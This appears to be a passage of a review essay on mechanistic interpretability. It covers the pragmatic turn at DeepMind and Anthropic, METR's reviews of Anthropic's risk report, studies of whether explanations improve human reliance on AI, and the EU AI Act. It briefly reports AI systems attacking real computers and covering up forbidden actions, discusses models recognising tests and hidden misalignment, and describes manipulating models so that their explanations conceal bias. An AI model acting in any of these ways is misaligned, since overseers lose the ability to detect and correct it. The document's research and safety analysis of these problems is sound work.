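In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues wrote that progress had disappointed them, in their own work and other people's. Several obstacles showed no sign of going away:

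- Superposition, especially when a feature is spread across layers.
- Reconstruction errors in learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders.
- Self-repair, which makes it hard to interpret the effect of removing a component.
- The length of modern tasks, in which a model samples thousands of tokens, uses tools and reacts to the results, so that one pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

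The team also criticized how the field measured its progress. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders, without knowing what a given error implied about their usefulness. It learned more from trying practical tasks, where the results were often poor. The team now picks a concrete problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested, and tries simple methods before complicated ones.

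Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving tractable. Lindsey also argues that the work is urgent because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative, and because Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted. Both teams continue to do basic research, and Nanda and colleagues still regard full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches worth pursuing.

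One researcher criticised the shift in the comments on DeepMind's post, arguing that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would be useful for, and that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that practical contests favour whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real risk, but DeepMind's approach allows for tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a planted motive or predicting the effect of an intervention.

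### Can interpretability provide assurance?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for ambitious interpretability work in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models that would probably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Developers would use it to diagnose problems and then check whether their fixes had worked. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, because he thought very powerful systems might arrive around then and considered it unacceptable not to know how they worked. Anthropic's own statement of December 2026 suggests that the goal is still some way off.

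In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that more effort would produce a complete explanation of a large model. They compared large models to the weather and the brain, complex systems that scientists rarely explain by following every small part. They argued that a model that needs an enormous number of weights may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and recommended studying and controlling its overall representations instead. Their argument does not count against narrower uses of mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing why a model answered in Russian.

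Nanda, who helped to found the field, takes a similar view of its limits. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want, though he also pointed to what the field had already achieved. A guarantee is the hardest thing to ask of interpretability because it requires showing that a harmful mechanism is absent. Finding such a mechanism is enough to raise an alarm, but a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong layer or tool.

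### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what developers currently rely on. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

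METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

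The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their reasoning still matters for interpretability. If a model is safe mainly because it could not do great harm, the same argument is weaker for more capable successors, and the case for their safety would have to rely more on evidence about what they compute. A second review suggests this could matter soon. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more access, the group again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

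<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: Goodfire's September 2026 probes are left out. The paper was refused as "not to be used", and the company page summarises the same paper, so its findings were not used either. -->

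## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems

An explanation of a network can be accurate without helping the people who rely on the network. For example, knowing that a skin classifier based its diagnosis on a mole's irregular border is useful to a doctor only if it helps them decide whether to accept the diagnosis. Many experiments have tested whether explanations improve such decisions, but very few used explanations from mechanistic interpretability.

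### Trust and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a person's trust in a model from the model's trustworthiness. It defines both in relation to a contract, which is something specific that the model is supposed to do. A person trusts a model to diagnose melanomas correctly if they believe it can do so and accept the risk that it will fail. The model is trustworthy in this respect if it can in fact do so. Either can exist without the other, so people misuse models they trust too much and leave good models unused when they trust them too little.

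Suppose dermatologists diagnose 80 per cent of moles correctly on their own. Half of them receive a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time, and the other half receive one that is right 60 per cent of the time:

| Classifier | Accuracy if they follow it | Accuracy if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 80% (disuse) |
| Unreliable | 60% (misuse) | 80% |

If they all ignore their classifiers, their average accuracy is 80 per cent. An explanation that persuades them all to follow their classifiers lowers the average to 77.5 per cent. An explanation that persuades only those with the reliable classifier raises it to 87.5 per cent. A survey of trust would show a larger increase for the first explanation, even though it lowered accuracy.

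Even a reliable classifier makes mistakes, so people also have to judge its individual answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A dermatologist who trusts a reliable classifier because of its polished interface has unwarranted trust, since the same interface would make a bad classifier equally convincing. They propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust in a model, making the model worse, and measuring their trust again. A larger change means that more of the original trust was warranted.

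### Early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Because the model is so simple, its weights are a complete and exact account of how it works. Nobody yet has such an account for a large image network.

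Participants who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its answers. The model was more accurate than they were, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants followed an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden.

The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference. A true and complete explanation can therefore make people worse at noticing errors, but its effect depends heavily on how it is presented.

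Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations: the AI alone was usually more accurate than people, whether or not they had its help. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0 per cent. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their score, even if it does not help them spot its mistakes.

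Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing the AI's answer and its confidence. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. On the book reviews, where most people could see the AI's mistakes unaided, highlighting the words behind its answer increased how often they corrected it by about 5 percentage points.

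### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Explanations written by language models are more fluent, but they have not clearly helped people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation. It did have a significant effect on how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. Much of the increase in following the AI came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

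*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. Overall, decisions improved by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When most of the advice is correct, agreeing with it more often would also improve decisions.

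These results may be weak because many explanations do not make an answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting the AI's answers only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. That would fit the book reviews, where readers could see from the highlighted words that the AI had misread them.

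Medical imaging has the largest body of evidence on image models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies covering 861 clinicians in total. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to make clinicians think more carefully, such as presenting contrasting explanations.

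The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better clinical decisions, but some of that benefit came from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved their accuracy from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent. Almost all of that gain came before they saw the explanatory heatmaps.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the two effects in the same way. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from 65 ultrasound images on their own, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations that compared parts of each image with parts of training images. The table puts their results beside those of two other studies:

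| Participants and task | On their own | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% correct | 89% correct | 88% correct |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans (reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues) | 82.5% correct | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
| 10 clinicians, age of a foetus (Nicolson and colleagues) | Wrong by 23.5 days | Wrong by 15.7 days | Wrong by 14.3 days |

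In all three studies, the AI's answer helped and the explanation made no significant further difference. In the study of ten clinicians, the model's estimates improved accuracy by 1.47 standard deviations and the explanations added another 0.26, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. The clinicians' responses also varied widely. After seeing explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would improve. The clinicians became slightly more confident but did not trust the model more.

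Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, is more favourable. It found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though they sometimes increased acceptance of wrong advice. Explanations can therefore help people trust the right systems, but developers should not assume that theirs will.

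### How little of this evidence is mechanistic

These results mostly concern heatmaps, highlighted words and written reasons. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods that Ud Din and colleagues counted, 45 were heatmaps and similar methods based on derivatives. Three were TCAV, and one was the method that found the dotted texture on the Northern Flicker. None used circuits or features from sparse autoencoders. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict the responses of individual neurons, but not whether this helped anyone decide when to rely on a network.

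*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is a rare controlled study of a display based on a model's activations. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. For each of several traits, such as empathy and flattery, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between a small language model's average activations with and without the trait. They scored each person's instructions by how far the activation at the end of the instructions lay along each direction. One of the study's two groups used the chatbot without seeing the scores, as a comparison.

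People who saw the scores trusted their chatbot more, but they did not revise their instructions more often. Their own predictions differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, so the display gave them new information. However, the scores varied in accuracy. In tests on artificial instructions, the intended level of a trait explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in its score for five traits, but only 34 per cent for making things up. The researchers did not test whether trust would fall if the chatbot or the scores were made worse, so the study cannot show that the extra trust was warranted.

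Features that are easy to read could also mislead people about which models to trust. In *Clarity* (2026), participants saw a list of the concepts an image model had used, such as a bird's solid back pattern, and judged whether its answer was correct. Their trust closely followed how clear the concepts were, and they tended to trust more accurate models less. Researchers who select features for being easy to name should therefore check that this doesn't just make every model look better.

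### What different people need

Someone who uses a model's answers needs to know which of them are likely to be wrong. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79 per cent of clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust, but their agreement does not show that explanations would improve their decisions. A circuit diagram would probably overwhelm a busy doctor. A short warning that a "ruler" feature had strongly affected a diagnosis could be more useful, because the doctor could check the photograph. Someone refused a loan usually needs to know the main reasons for the decision and what would have changed it.

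Developers have the most to gain from features and circuits because they have the weights, can test an explanation by changing the network, and can use a partial explanation to decide what to investigate. For example, the SemanticLens audit of a skin classifier showed which training photographs needed attention without explaining the whole network.

An auditor needs evidence that the developer cannot easily fake. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a developer who finds that an income prediction model is biased and, instead of fixing the bias, retrains the model slightly so that its explanations no longer reveal it, with hardly any change in accuracy. The paper showed that this kind of manipulation works against leading explanation methods of the time, and feature visualizations can be manipulated in a similar way. Auditors therefore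 need access to the weights and the ability to run their own interventions. Features and circuits can then help them find faults, but cannot show that a model has none.

Regulators need requirements they can enforce across many companies. They can require test results, records of the training data and a way for people to override the system. A circuit is harder to use as a standard because several circuits can pass the same tests for one behaviour.

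Most people will never examine a network, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that their trust can still be warranted if it rests on a model's record, suitable tests or an expert's opinion. Expert opinion is probably the main way mechanistic findings could affect public trust, and it works only if the experts are competent and independent enough to report bad results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

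The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Four provisions bear on explanation:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, limitations and known risks.
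- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on most of the systems in that list significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

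None of these provisions requires an account of a model's internal mechanism. Annex IV comes closest, requiring a provider's technical documentation to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms. A provider could do this by describing the design, the training and what the system optimises, without identifying any features inside the model. A bank could similarly answer a request under Article 86 by naming the facts that counted against an applicant. An account of features or circuits could support the documentation or the bank's answer, but the law does not prescribe a method. The EU's older data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, also without mentioning neurons or circuits.

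Article 14 comes closest to the concern the experiments raise because it names over-reliance as a risk. Adding a convincing heatmap could make that risk worse, so tests with the people who will oversee the system would be better evidence of a provider's compliance than the heatmap alone.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and set fixed later dates. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A skin classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to the second group, which Article 86 does not cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but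 it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That duty does not require an explanation of how the chatbot works.
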